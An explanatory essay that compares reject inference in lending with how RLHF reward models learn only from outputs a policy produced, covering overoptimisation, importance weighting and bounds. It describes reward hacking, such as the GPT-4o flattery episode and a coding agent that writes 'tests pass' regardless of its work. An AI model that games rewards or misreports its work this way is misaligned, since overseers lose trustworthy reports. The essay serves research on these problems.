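# Reward models trained only on outputs the policy chose to produce

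## How lenders and reward models come to see only part of the evidence

A lender uses a credit score to estimate how likely each applicant is to default, and lends only to those who score well enough. It later sees which borrowers repay, but not how the refused applicants would have repaid. The lender therefore builds its next score only from data on accepted applicants, although that score must rank everyone who applies. Credit analysts have worked on this problem for decades. Their methods, called reject inference, estimate how refused applicants would have repaid in order to build or test a credit score. One of the simplest, listed in the Open Risk Manual's *Reject Inference* entry, scores the refused applicants with the model built on accepted ones, labels each as good or bad by a cut-off, and refits the model on all applicants. According to the same entry, real repayment data on refused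 applicants is still the preferred remedy.

Companies that train large language models face a similar gap. They train a reward model on human or AI judgements of outputs, then use its scores to train the language model. The judgements cover only outputs that some model produced and a person or an AI compared. Behaviour that the language model never produces, or has stopped producing, generates no judgements, yet the reward model still has to score it.

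No published study seems to apply reject inference by name to reward models. Results from lending therefore apply to reward models only by analogy, and the strength of that analogy depends on how closely the two settings match.

### Selective labels

Lending is one case of a wider pattern, which *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes using bail hearings. Only defendants whom a judge releases before trial can fail to turn up in court, so the records contain no outcome for those held in jail. Data with outcomes only for cases that an earlier decision let through have selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a medical example in which a hospital has routine measurements for all its patients, but a final diagnosis only for those whom a doctor sent for the test.

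More data of the same kind does not supply the missing outcomes. A bank that doubles its loan book under the same cut-off learns more about the sort of person it already accepts. How well the labelled cases can stand in for the rest depends on whether the earlier decision used only features available to the model or also used something else, such as a defendant's manner in court. Statisticians call the labels missing at random in the first case.

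Selective evidence makes testing harder as well as training. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the core difficulty to evaluation data that come from the decision system one hopes to improve. The 2017 paper offers a partial solution called contraction, which relies on judges differing in leniency. An analyst takes the defendants whom a lenient judge released, lets the algorithm choose which of them to detain until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares the failure rates. This comparison needs only outcomes that are on record. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, build on the same fact, that a person left unlabeled by one decision-maker might have been labeled by another.

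### How choices become scores

The usual way to build and use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback on a model's outputs, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and optimising the original model against the reward model's scores. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each prompt.

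Feedback mostly takes the form of comparisons, in which the policy samples two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that comparisons are preferred because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some projects show people more answers at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

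The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score *r* and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If labellers choose A 90% of the time, training widens the difference towards 2.2, which matches that rate. Scores of 12 and 11 would also have given 73%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book. A loan's outcome is a fact about that loan alone, whereas a preference only compares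 two answers, and the preferred one may still be poor.

In practice, developers make a reward model by replacing the final layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. The reward model will score any text, including text unlike anything people have compared. The score alone doesn't show whether it is based on a thousand comparisons or none.

RLHF is now only part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward the policy for passing the check. The online version of Lambert's RLHF Book discusses RLHF alongside this newer method and describes RLHF as the method for qualities that are hard to specify, such as style and subtle human preferences. For those qualities, developers have little to go on except the judgements.

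### How scores change the policy

Once the reward model exists, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues warn that, left unchecked, this process can drive the policy to exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Lambert's examples include repeated text, switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in badly wrong answers. Overoptimisation is the general term for training in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward, the quality the score is meant to measure, stalls or falls.

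The common safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from those of its starting point. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use one. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π the policy in training, π_ref the frozen starting policy (the reference), and β the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The best policy takes each answer's probability under the reference, multiplies it by *e* raised to the power *r*/β, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

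In an invented example, a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D. Labellers have compared A and B many times, so the reward model's scores for those two are accurate. They have never seen C or D, which the starting policy seldom writes, and the model's scores for both are inaccurate.

| Answer | Real quality | Starting probability | Reward score | Probability after training, β = 1 | Probability after training, β = 0.5 |
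| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | good | 50% | 1 | 57% | 11% |
| B | fair | 48% | 0 | 20% | 1.4% |
| C | bad | 1% | 4 | 23% | 88% |
| D | excellent | 1% | −2 | 0.06% | 0.0005% |

Answer C is exploited behaviour, which the policy produces often because the reward model scores it too high. Answer D is avoided behaviour, which the policy doesn't produce, or no longer produces, because it scored low or because the policy never tried it. Exploited behaviour always involves a mistake by the reward model, but avoided behaviour may not. Most of what a policy avoids is presumably gibberish, insults and wrong answers, just as many refused loan applicants really would have defaulted. But someone who sees only what the policy produces can't distinguish a wrongly avoided answer like D from the gibberish, since both are missing.

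The KL penalty restrains exploitation, as the last two columns show, but it does almost nothing to stop a rare good answer from disappearing. It averages over the outputs that the trained policy produces, so an answer the policy has dropped hardly counts. Deleting a 1% answer and sharing its probability among the rest gives a KL divergence of about 0.01, while raising a 1% answer to 23% gives about 0.53.

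In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that praised and agreed with nearly anything users wrote, then withdrew it three days later. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert uses the episode as an example of overoptimisation. According to Lambert, one reward signal had overpowered the primary ones, but offline benchmarks looked good and users in trial comparisons preferred the new version.

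Behaviour that a policy avoids produces no incidents to cite, so any example must be partly conjecture. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that labellers who must choose answers that satisfy certain constraints can come to prefer evasive or insubstantial ones. A reward model that learned this preference would give lower scores to frank answers to sensitive questions, and the policy would stop producing them. Labellers would then never see a frank answer, even if later versions of the policy could write one well.

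### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The correspondence runs as follows.

| | Lending | Reward modelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case | An applicant | An output, with its prompt |
| What lets it through | Approval of the loan | The policy samples it, and the developer sends it for judgement |
| What the label records | Repayment or default | A judge's choice between outputs |
| What learns from the labels | A credit score | A reward model |
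| What has no label | Refused applicants | Outputs nobody sampled, and sampled outputs nobody judged |

The closest parallel to this table in the reward-model literature is in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025), which borrows the language of medical trials. A prompt with two answers is the treatment, the labeller is the patient, and the preference is the outcome. Each labeller has a potential preference for every pair of texts they might have read, but the data include only their preference for the pair they did read. The standard guarantee that the other preferences can be inferred requires every possible combination of texts to have some chance of appearing, and the paper points out that text is far too varied for a dataset to come close to this. It therefore assumes that a limited set of features, such as tone, length and correctness, determines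 the reward, so that the reward for an unseen text can be estimated from seen texts with the same features. This assumption helps only if the features appear in enough combinations. If every answer about work is formal, we cannot learn from the data how much people would like an informal one.

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, a study of credit scoring with data from a consumer lender, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain that the lender has the attributes of both accepted and refused applicants on record, and only the refused applicants' repayment is missing. Reject inference uses those records. An output the policy never samples is more like a person who never applied for a loan. It usually has no record, because nobody has written it, and the possible texts are too many to list. But during training, the policy also produces many outputs that the reward model scores and no person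 reads. Like refused applications, these are recorded but unlabeled, so lending methods have the best chance of transferring to them.

Missing outputs are easier to recover than missing repayments. A developer can ask the policy, another model or a person to write an answer that the policy doesn't usually produce, and then have someone compare it with the usual one. To learn how a refused applicant would have repaid, a lender must lend money it expects to lose and wait to see what is repaid. Few lenders have done this and shared the results. Kozodoi and colleagues had a sample of randomly approved loans and could point to only three earlier papers with similar data. Human judgements of outputs still cost money, and Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks. AI judges are much cheaper, although Lambert notes that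 frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Choosing which answers to write may be the larger obstacle, since a developer can pay for a judgement of any particular output but not of all of them.

The policy also changes in response to the score, and this problem is worse in reward modelling than in lending. Loan applicants do react to scoring rules, and Valdrighi and colleagues consider applicants who adjust their details to win approval without becoming any more likely to repay. But lenders do not set out to produce such applicants, whereas RLHF deliberately pushes the policy towards high scores. Lambert describes reinforcement learning as a very strong optimiser that extracts whatever increase in reward it can find. The equivalent in lending would be for every applicant to use an adviser with unlimited access to the credit score. Scoring errors that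 would have affected a few unusual applicants could then affect most of the loan book.

### A fixed reward model and a retrained one

The amount of damage depends on whether people judge the new outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, allowed for two arrangements. In one, people judge outputs of an early policy, and the reward model trained on those judgements stays fixed while the policy trains. In the other, developers keep collecting judgements on new samples and periodically retrain the reward model. Iterated RLHF repeats the cycle of sampling, judging, and retraining the reward model and the policy. Casper and colleagues describe this repetition as normal practice, and Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2.

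If the reward model stays fixed, the policy drifts away from the kinds of outputs that labellers judged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can then exploit the reward model even if the model is accurate on the comparisons it learned from. In the four-answer case, C would grow from 1% of outputs to 23% without any labeller reading it. A theoretical paper, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), includes this mismatch between the preference data and the policy's outputs in its account of how well RLHF generalises. It notes that collecting preference data closer to what the trained policy produces can reduce the mismatch.

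Retraining supplies such data. If the developer drew 1,000 on-policy samples (outputs from the current policy) after training with β = 1, about 230 of them would be C. Labellers would repeatedly reject C, and its score would fall. The same 1,000 samples would probably contain no D, so its score of −2 would remain a guess. People therefore get more chances to correct a score that is too high than one that is too low, because the policy produces overrated outputs more often.

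Real projects often fall between the two arrangements, because the answers people compare need not all come from the current policy. Lambert notes that practitioners use "on-policy" loosely, for data from the current family of models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human-written references and various baselines. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that the choice of rejected answer in each pair determines which distinctions the reward model can learn, and the same is true of the choice of sources. A human reference summary can do for a reward model roughly what the lenient judge does in the bail data, by recording a case that the current policy would have excluded, but only for the kinds of answer the human writers happened to produce.

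## What labelled cases can and cannot reveal about the rest

A lender that always follows its credit-score cut-off has better evidence about the people it refused than one whose loan officers sometimes overrule the score, because the officers act on unrecorded impressions.

### Three ways for a label to be missing

The usual classification of missing data comes from the statisticians Little and Rubin. *An Overview of Model Based Reject Inference for Credit Scoring* (Feelders, 2003) gives a lending example of each type. Here *V* stands for the features available to a model, *G* is the outcome (1 if good, 0 if bad), and *L* is 1 if the outcome is on record and 0 if not.

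| Labels are missing | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| completely at random | P(L=1 \| V, G) = P(L=1) | The lender tosses a coin for each applicant |
| at random | P(L=1 \| V, G) = P(L=1 \| V) | The lender refuses everyone whose score, computed from V, is below a cut-off |
| not at random | P(L=1 \| V, G) ≠ P(L=1 \| V) | The lender uses the cut-off but sometimes overrides it for reasons not in V |

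"Missing at random" is an odd name for what a strict cut-off produces, since the cut-off leaves nothing to chance. The term means that, among applicants with the same visible features, those with and without a recorded outcome would repay at the same rate:

$$P(G=1 \mid V, L=1) = P(G=1 \mid V, L=0)$$

If labels are missing at random given the observed variables *V*, a model that predicts repayment from *V* can learn from accepted applicants alone and still estimate the right quantity for everyone. If labels are missing not at random, the model learns a repayment rate that holds only for the people the lender chose.

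Labels that were missing at random can later become missing not at random. Kozodoi and colleagues mention lenders that can no longer use a feature from an old score, perhaps because of a new privacy rule. The old decisions were mechanical, but the labels are now missing not at random for an analyst who can't see that feature.

Researchers disagree about which category describes lending. In *A Maximum Likelihood Approach for Reject Inference*, Chen and Åstebro (2005) argue that most reject inference deals with labels missing not at random, because a lender with an accurate score refuses mainly people who would have defaulted. By the definitions above, though, a cut-off on recorded features leaves labels missing at random however accurate the score is. With an accurate score, the problem is instead that the lender has no labelled cases below the cut-off.

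Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* that the data cannot settle whether applicants who got no loan differ in risk from borrowers with the same features, because a test would need those applicants' outcomes. They also question the common assumption that those applicants must be worse risks. Some were offered a loan but took a better one elsewhere, and some borrowers got a loan despite a low score because they had shown an operator proof that they could repay.

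### Why the refused applicants' records add so little

A lender has the application forms of everyone it refused, but Hand and Henley (1993) concluded in *Can reject inference ever work?* that the distribution of these applicants cannot help predict repayment without additional assumptions.

The reason is visible once the repayment rate is split into its parts:

$$P(G=1 \mid V) = P(G=1 \mid V, L=1)\,P(L=1 \mid V) + P(G=1 \mid V, L=0)\,P(L=0 \mid V)$$

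A lender receives applications from 100 people with identical features, accepts 80, and sees 60 of those repay. Its records supply every term needed to calculate the overall repayment rate except P(G=1 | V, L=0), the repayment rate among the 20 it refused. The records are equally consistent with all 20 or none of them having repaid if accepted. Another thousand refused applications would improve the lender's estimate of how many people with these features apply and get refused, but would add no information about whether those people would repay.

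Some popular methods are meant to correct for this by assigning outcomes to refused applicants. One gives each refused applicant a fractional outcome, equal to the existing model's predicted probability of repayment, and then refits the model on everybody. Ehrhardt and colleagues showed that for logistic regression, the standard model in credit scoring, this returns exactly the model the lender started with. A simpler method, which labels each refused applicant good or bad by a cut-off, makes the model worse. It counts someone with a 60% chance of repaying as a certain repayer, so the refitted predictions end up too close to 0 and 1, and more data doesn't remove the error.

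Added assumptions can make the application forms useful. If the features of good applicants follow one bell curve and those of bad applicants another, the overall spread of features gives some information about how many of each there are. Ehrhardt and colleagues simulated such applicants and found that a model built on this assumption beat logistic regression once the cut-off excluded many of them. But they generated the applicants to fit the assumption, and a lender would have to accept without proof that real applicants fit it too.

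Banasik and Crook (2017), in *Lean Models and Reject Inference*, explain a further part of Hand and Henley's case. If a single model describes accepted and refused applicants equally well, the accepted ones are enough to estimate it, though with less precision. If no single model does, the lender's model is wrong and needs replacing. Either way, reject inference seems to have no use. They defend it on practical grounds, because a lender can't tell which situation it is in. Gayler (2017), in *A case study of reject inference*, notes that purely internal methods should not work in principle but have a reputation for working well enough. The paper then describes a dataset where outside repayment records showed that extrapolating from accepted applicants was very misleading.

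A language model developer is in a similar position when its reward model has scored many outputs that no person has read. Nobody seems to have tested whether Hand and Henley's argument carries over to this case, but if it does, retraining the reward model on its own scores for those outputs adds no information about their quality. Any gain would have to come from an assumption, such as that similar answers are about equally good.

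### Weights, Heckman's correction and bounds

Importance weighting gives some labelled cases more weight than others so that the sample resembles a different population. In the version Banasik and Crook describe, the lender sorts applicants into bands by how likely they were to be accepted. If a band contains 50 accepted and 150 refused applicants, each accepted applicant counts four times, once for themselves and three times for refused applicants.

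This method assumes that accepted and refused applicants in the same band repay at the same rate, so that labels are missing at random. It also assumes that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, consider the second assumption rarely reasonable where people decide who gets a label. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, in which case no released defendant can represent that group. Banasik and Crook note that the method also fails when a lender has applied a known score without overrides.

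The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Overrides give the lender some labelled cases below the cut-off, but they are also the usual reason labels are missing not at random. Feelders suggests satisfying both by refusing people below the cut-off with probability 0.95 instead of always, and adds that this might be a bit expensive.

Ehrhardt and colleagues show that, even where both assumptions hold, weighting is unnecessary if the model can represent the truth. Weighting helps a model that is too simple by making it fit best where most of the population is, but it reduces precision. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyses the records of a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. The bank had accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so a few new customers had to represent very many, and the largest weight was 307. The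 effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry the same information, was 342.

Heckman's 1979 correction is meant for labels missing not at random. It uses one equation to predict acceptance and another to predict repayment, each from the recorded features plus an unrecorded part, which for acceptance covers things like an officer's impression. The method assumes that the two unrecorded parts follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. When ρ is zero, labels are missing at random.

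The first step fits the acceptance equation and estimates how favourable each accepted applicant's unrecorded part was. Accepted applicants whose recorded features made acceptance unlikely must have had something else in their favour. Under the normal assumption, the unrecorded part averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean for those who had a 10% chance of acceptance, and 0.2 for those who had a 90% chance. The second step adds this estimate to the repayment equation as an extra feature. Its coefficient absorbs the effect of the officers' choices, so the other coefficients apply to all applicants.

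The results depend on the shape of a distribution that nobody observes. Feelders describes the normality assumption as untestable and the results as highly sensitive to it. He also lists several applications of the method to real loans in which the estimate of ρ was negative, which would mean that accepted applicants were worse risks than refused ones with the same features. That may be true of some lenders, but the negative estimates could equally be a sign that the assumption was wrong.

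An outside variable would reduce the dependence on assumptions about shape. Bücker studies one kind, a shadow variable, which predicts repayment but did not influence the lender's decision. An earlier analysis of the German bank used months at the current address, which barely predicted repayment. The resulting estimate put a good applicant's odds of acceptance at 939 times those of a bad applicant with the same recorded features, with a 95% range of 1.6 to about 630,000.

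Bücker gives a proof that explains this result. If a lender selects people with a score optimised to predict repayment, any feature that improves the score will affect who gets a loan, and so can't be a shadow variable. The exceptions are features that matter in a way the score cannot represent, such as one whose square predicts repayment when the score is linear. A policy trained on a reward model's scores selects in much the same way, since any feature of the text that raises the score will influence what the policy writes. By analogy, usable shadow variables should be scarce there too.

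Worst-case bounds make no assumption about the missing outcomes:

$$P(G=1 \mid V, L=1)\,P(L=1 \mid V) \;\le\; P(G=1 \mid V) \;\le\; P(G=1 \mid V, L=1)\,P(L=1 \mid V) + P(L=0 \mid V)$$

For the 100 applicants above, the repayment rate must be between 60% and 80%. The width of this range equals the share of applicants refused, so if the lender refuses everyone, the range is 0 to 100% and is useless. Assuming that refused applicants are no better than accepted ones lowers the upper limit to 75%, although Feelders wonders whether that assumes what needs to be shown.

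A compromise is to assume a limit on how much the unrecorded reasons can matter. Bücker applied such a limit to the bank's existing customers, allowing a good applicant to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with the same recorded features. Of the nine coefficients that had looked statistically significant in the model of accepted customers, only the one for the lowest class of credit-bureau rating kept its sign with 95% confidence.

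Wide bounds can be enough to choose between two options. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study algorithms that make decisions about two groups of people. In some cases they can construct an algorithm that is more accurate than the existing one for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

### When the reward model sees the whole text

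In the simplest form of RLHF, the probability that the policy writes a given answer depends only on the text of the prompt and the answer, and the reward model sees both. Labels are therefore missing at random, as long as the developer doesn't use other information to choose which answers people judge. The developer also knows the sampling probabilities, because the policy computes them as it writes, whereas a lender has to estimate the probability that an applicant was approved.

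This is a better starting point than most lenders have, but overoptimisation still happens. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes it to a change in the policy's outputs combined with a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly. Suppose readers like longer answers up to 300 words and then lose patience, while the reward model can only add a fixed amount per word. If the old policy nearly always wrote short answers, the best fit is a positive amount per word, and labelling more short answers would not change that. The reward model would then give a very high score to a 2,000-word answer from a new policy, even though readers would lose patience with it.

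A more flexible reward model could represent the turn at 300 words, and it would learn the turn if the old policy sometimes wrote long answers. If that policy never did, flexibility doesn't help, and the scores for long answers depend on how the model happens to extrapolate.

For the case where the model is too simple, Ackermann and colleagues propose importance weighting. Since people judge answers in pairs, the weight of a pair is the product of two ratios:

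$$w(A,B) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

Weighting the labelled data led to better policies in simulations by Ackermann and colleagues. The method requires the old policy to give some probability to everything the new one writes. They observe that language models always satisfy this, because their final layer gives every possible text a probability above zero. This guarantee helps little in practice, because a text with a probability of one in a trillion will not be in the data. Their bound on the reward model's error also grows in proportion to the largest weight.

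For example, the old policy might have used a certain style in one answer per thousand, while the new policy uses it in half.

| | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Expected number in 10,000 old samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in the style | 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 | 10 |
| All other answers | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9,990 |

The standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights:

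$$\frac{(10 \times 500 + 9{,}990 \times 0.5)^2}{10 \times 500^2 + 9{,}990 \times 0.5^2} \approx 40$$

The 10,000 labelled answers provide about as much information as 40 answers from the new policy would. Half of the weighted evidence comes from ten of them, so if two of those ten were unusually good, the reward model would overrate the style.

The problem is worse for comparisons. Among 10,000 pairs of old answers, about 20 will have the style on one side. A pair with the style on both sides would have a weight of 250,000, and there is only about a 1% chance that the data include even one. Yet a quarter of the new policy's pairs would be of this kind, and these would most directly teach the reward model to tell good answers in the style from bad ones. The usual check would not reveal the gap, because an effective sample size computed from the pairs in hand counts only pairs that are present.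 It would be about 45, while the long-run figure is 0.16. Bücker found the same kind of error in simulated data, where the effective sample size computed from the sample was too optimistic, and more so the more extreme the weights had to be.

The Bradley–Terry formula causes part of the problem. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model depends on the policy that supplied its training data, even when the data are unlimited. The reward model gives each answer a single score, which reflects how that answer fared against the policy's other answers.

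Suppose people prefer answer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. A group can have circular preferences like these even if no member does. If the policy writes only A and B, the reward model correctly scores A above B. But if the policy writes C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each, nearly every comparison involves C. Because C usually beats A and usually loses to B, the reward model scores B well above A. It predicts that people will choose B over A about 84% of the time, but they do so only 30% of the time. No amount of further data from that policy would correct this error.

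If people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, a sufficiently flexible reward model would learn the same score differences from any policy that produces all three answers. The dependence on the policy is therefore another result of using a model too simple to describe how people choose.

Munos and colleagues recommend a preference model, which reads two answers together and predicts which one people will choose. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, it learns the correct 70% for every pair that appears, however often each appears. That makes it easier to reuse in the next round of training, whereas a reward model has to be retrained. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data a preference model will also be less accurate on rarer pairs. It has no more information than a reward model does about an answer that nobody has sampled.

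### When the same text has different work behind it

In many tasks that language models now do, the text a judge reads omits much of the work. A coding agent, for example, edits files, runs programs and then writes a short report. Suppose a reward model is given only the report, while the labels come from engineers who checked the code. Of 100 reports, 40 contain the words "tests pass".

| | Good work | Bad work | Total |
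| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report says "tests pass" | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Report does not say it | 4 | 56 | 60 |

The reward model learns that a report containing "tests pass" has a 0.9 chance of describing good work, and a report without the phrase has about a 0.07 chance. Both figures are accurate, but training against this reward model then produces a policy that always writes the phrase. If the work behind the reports stays the same, 40 reports in 100 describe good work, and the reward model scores every report at 0.9.

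The old policy wrote the phrase mostly when the tests had passed, so the phrase was evidence about the code. The new policy writes it whether or not they passed, so it is no longer evidence, and a reward model given only the text cannot detect the change.

As with the loan officer's override, the old policy decided when to use the phrase from knowledge that the reward model doesn't have. Of the 100 pieces of work, it included the phrase in its reports on 90% of the good ones and 7% of the bad ones. Labels for reports with the phrase are therefore missing not at random. The labelled cases with the phrase lack 60 pieces of work whose reports would include it under the new policy, and 56 of those are bad.

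Importance weighting leaves the estimate at 0.9 here, because every report with the phrase gets the same weight, 2.5. The effective sample size is 40 out of 100, which is too high to indicate a problem. Worst-case bounds are more informative. The old policy used the phrase for 40% of the work, and 90% of that work was good, so the success rate when every report has the phrase must be between 36% and 96%. The true rate, 40%, is near the bottom of that range. Giving the reward model the test log as well as the report would remove the problem, because the log would show why the policy wrote the phrase.

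The example depends on labels that record something beyond the text. If the judges, like the reward model, had read only the reports, they would presumably approve of "tests pass" as often under the new policy as under the old. The reward model would then predict their approval correctly, and labels would be missing at random with respect to approval. The error would be in the labels, because approval would no longer track the quality of the code. In either case the developer gets a high score for bad work, but more judgements of the new reports would help only if the judges can check the code.

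### Several decision-makers, or several models

Chen and colleagues work out when one loan officer's records can validly be used to infer the outcomes missing from another's. The officers must differ in whom they accept, and which officer an applicant gets must be unrelated to anything hidden about the applicant, as it would be under random assignment. The choice of officer must also affect only whether the outcome is recorded.

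Under these conditions the lender can compute worst-case bounds on the repayment rate for each officer and keep only the range that satisfies all of them. If a lenient officer accepts 80% of applicants with certain features, and 75% of those repay, the bounds are 60% to 80%. A strict officer accepts 50%, of whom 90% repay, which gives 45% to 95% and doesn't narrow the range. A third officer, who chooses unusually, also accepts 50%, but half of them default. This gives 25% to 75%, so the combined range narrows to 60% to 75%. An officer with poor judgement can be informative because the records then include bad loans that the others would have avoided.

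To get an exact figure, the lender must also assume, roughly, that the hidden features that make one officer more willing than another to accept an applicant are unrelated to repayment. The lender can then take the share of each officer's applicants who were accepted and repaid, and divide the difference between the two shares by the difference between the officers' acceptance rates. For the lenient and strict officers this is (60% − 45%) / (80% − 50%), or 50%. The overall repayment rate can't be that low, because 60% of all the lenient officer's applicants were accepted and repaid. The 50% is the repayment rate of the marginal applicants, those whom only the lenient officer would accept, and the extra assumption wrongly applies it to everyone. Chen and colleagues regard the assumption as often implausible. In their experiment with 10,459 home loans and ten simulated officers, the method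 that used bounds did better than the exact method even when the assumption held, perhaps because the ratio is hard to estimate.

A developer could try the same thing by picking at random which of several models answers each prompt. This should work well for missing support. In the style example, suppose half of the 10,000 samples come from a second model that uses the style half the time. The sample then contains about 2,500 answers in the style, the largest weight falls from 500 to 2, and the effective sample size rises from 40 to about 7,500.

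For hidden work it should fail, because one of the conditions no longer holds. A defendant is the same person whichever judge hears the case, but the model that writes "tests pass" usually also wrote the code, so changing the model changes the case as well as the decision. Suppose the developer adds 100 reports from a second model that does equally good work but always writes the phrase. Of the 140 reports that now contain the phrase, 76 (54%) describe good work. That figure matches neither the first model's rate of 90% nor the second's rate of 40%. Having several models report on the same finished piece of code would be closer to the courtroom arrangement, because the work would stay fixed while the reporting habits varied. These conclusions follow from Chen and colleagues' conditions and still need testing on reward models.

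When decision-makers agree, there is no variation between them to use. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating their agreement as a label. They worked with records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate and outcomes are recorded only for those calls. If a model of the staff's decisions gave a call less than a 5% chance of investigation, the researchers added it to the training data as a case with no bad outcome. This assumes that experts who consistently agree are right. The researchers leave the possibility that the experts share a misconception to later work.

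For reward models, the rule would be to lower the score of any output that no available model writes. This would be safe for gibberish but riskier for an unusual but excellent answer. Models that learned from similar text and similar human preferences are likely to avoid many of the same outputs, so their agreement is weak evidence that those outputs are bad.

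## What happens when a model is retrained on cases it selected

A lender that rebuilds its credit score every year, or a developer that runs several rounds of RLHF, uses each model to choose the cases that train the next one. As the earlier example with four answers showed, such retraining tends to correct scores that are too high but not scores that are too low, because the policy mostly writes answers with high scores. An answer can be underrated just because its first few labels were low by chance.

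Suppose a policy can answer in one of two styles. Style A is good 60% of the time, and thousands of labels have established that figure. Style B is good 80% of the time but has only three labels. The policy is greedy, meaning that it always uses the style with the higher observed success rate. The chance that B's three labels include one good result or none is

$$0.2^3 + 3 \times 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.104$$

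In those cases B's observed rate is 33% or zero. The policy then uses only A. B gets no more labels, so the policy never returns to it.

The policy could still drop B after the third label. Two good results out of three give B an observed rate of 67%, so the policy keeps using it, but one more bad result would lower the rate to 50%. If the developer updates the policy after every label, the total chance that it ever drops B is about 25%.

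If style C, which is good only 40% of the time, replaces B, then C looks better than A after three labels in 35% of cases. Overrating C is therefore more than three times as likely as underrating B at the same stage. But the policy then uses C and collects more labels on it. On average, fewer than ten more labels bring C's observed rate below 60%, and the policy returns to A.

### The hot stove effect

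*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) described this pattern in people and organisations and called it the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's observation, retold in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a hot stove or a cold one. Denrell and March showed that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against risky and novel options. Risky options have more variable results, so they are more likely to start badly. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also keeps learners longer with options that really are poor.

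A policy in training often makes a style rarer without dropping it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains even then. In his example, an option's payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final average is −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. This happens because ten new payoffs shrink a first average of +1 to about 0.17 in expectation, while one new payoff shrinks a first average of −1 only to about −0.67.

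This bias fades as observations accumulate, so a style that still makes up 1% of outputs should eventually get a fair score, but a style too rare to appear in the samples will not. Better statistics don't remove the bias entirely. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who allow correctly for how little they have seen. Their estimates are right on average, but if good early results lead to larger samples, more than half end up with an estimate below the average for all the options they might have faced.

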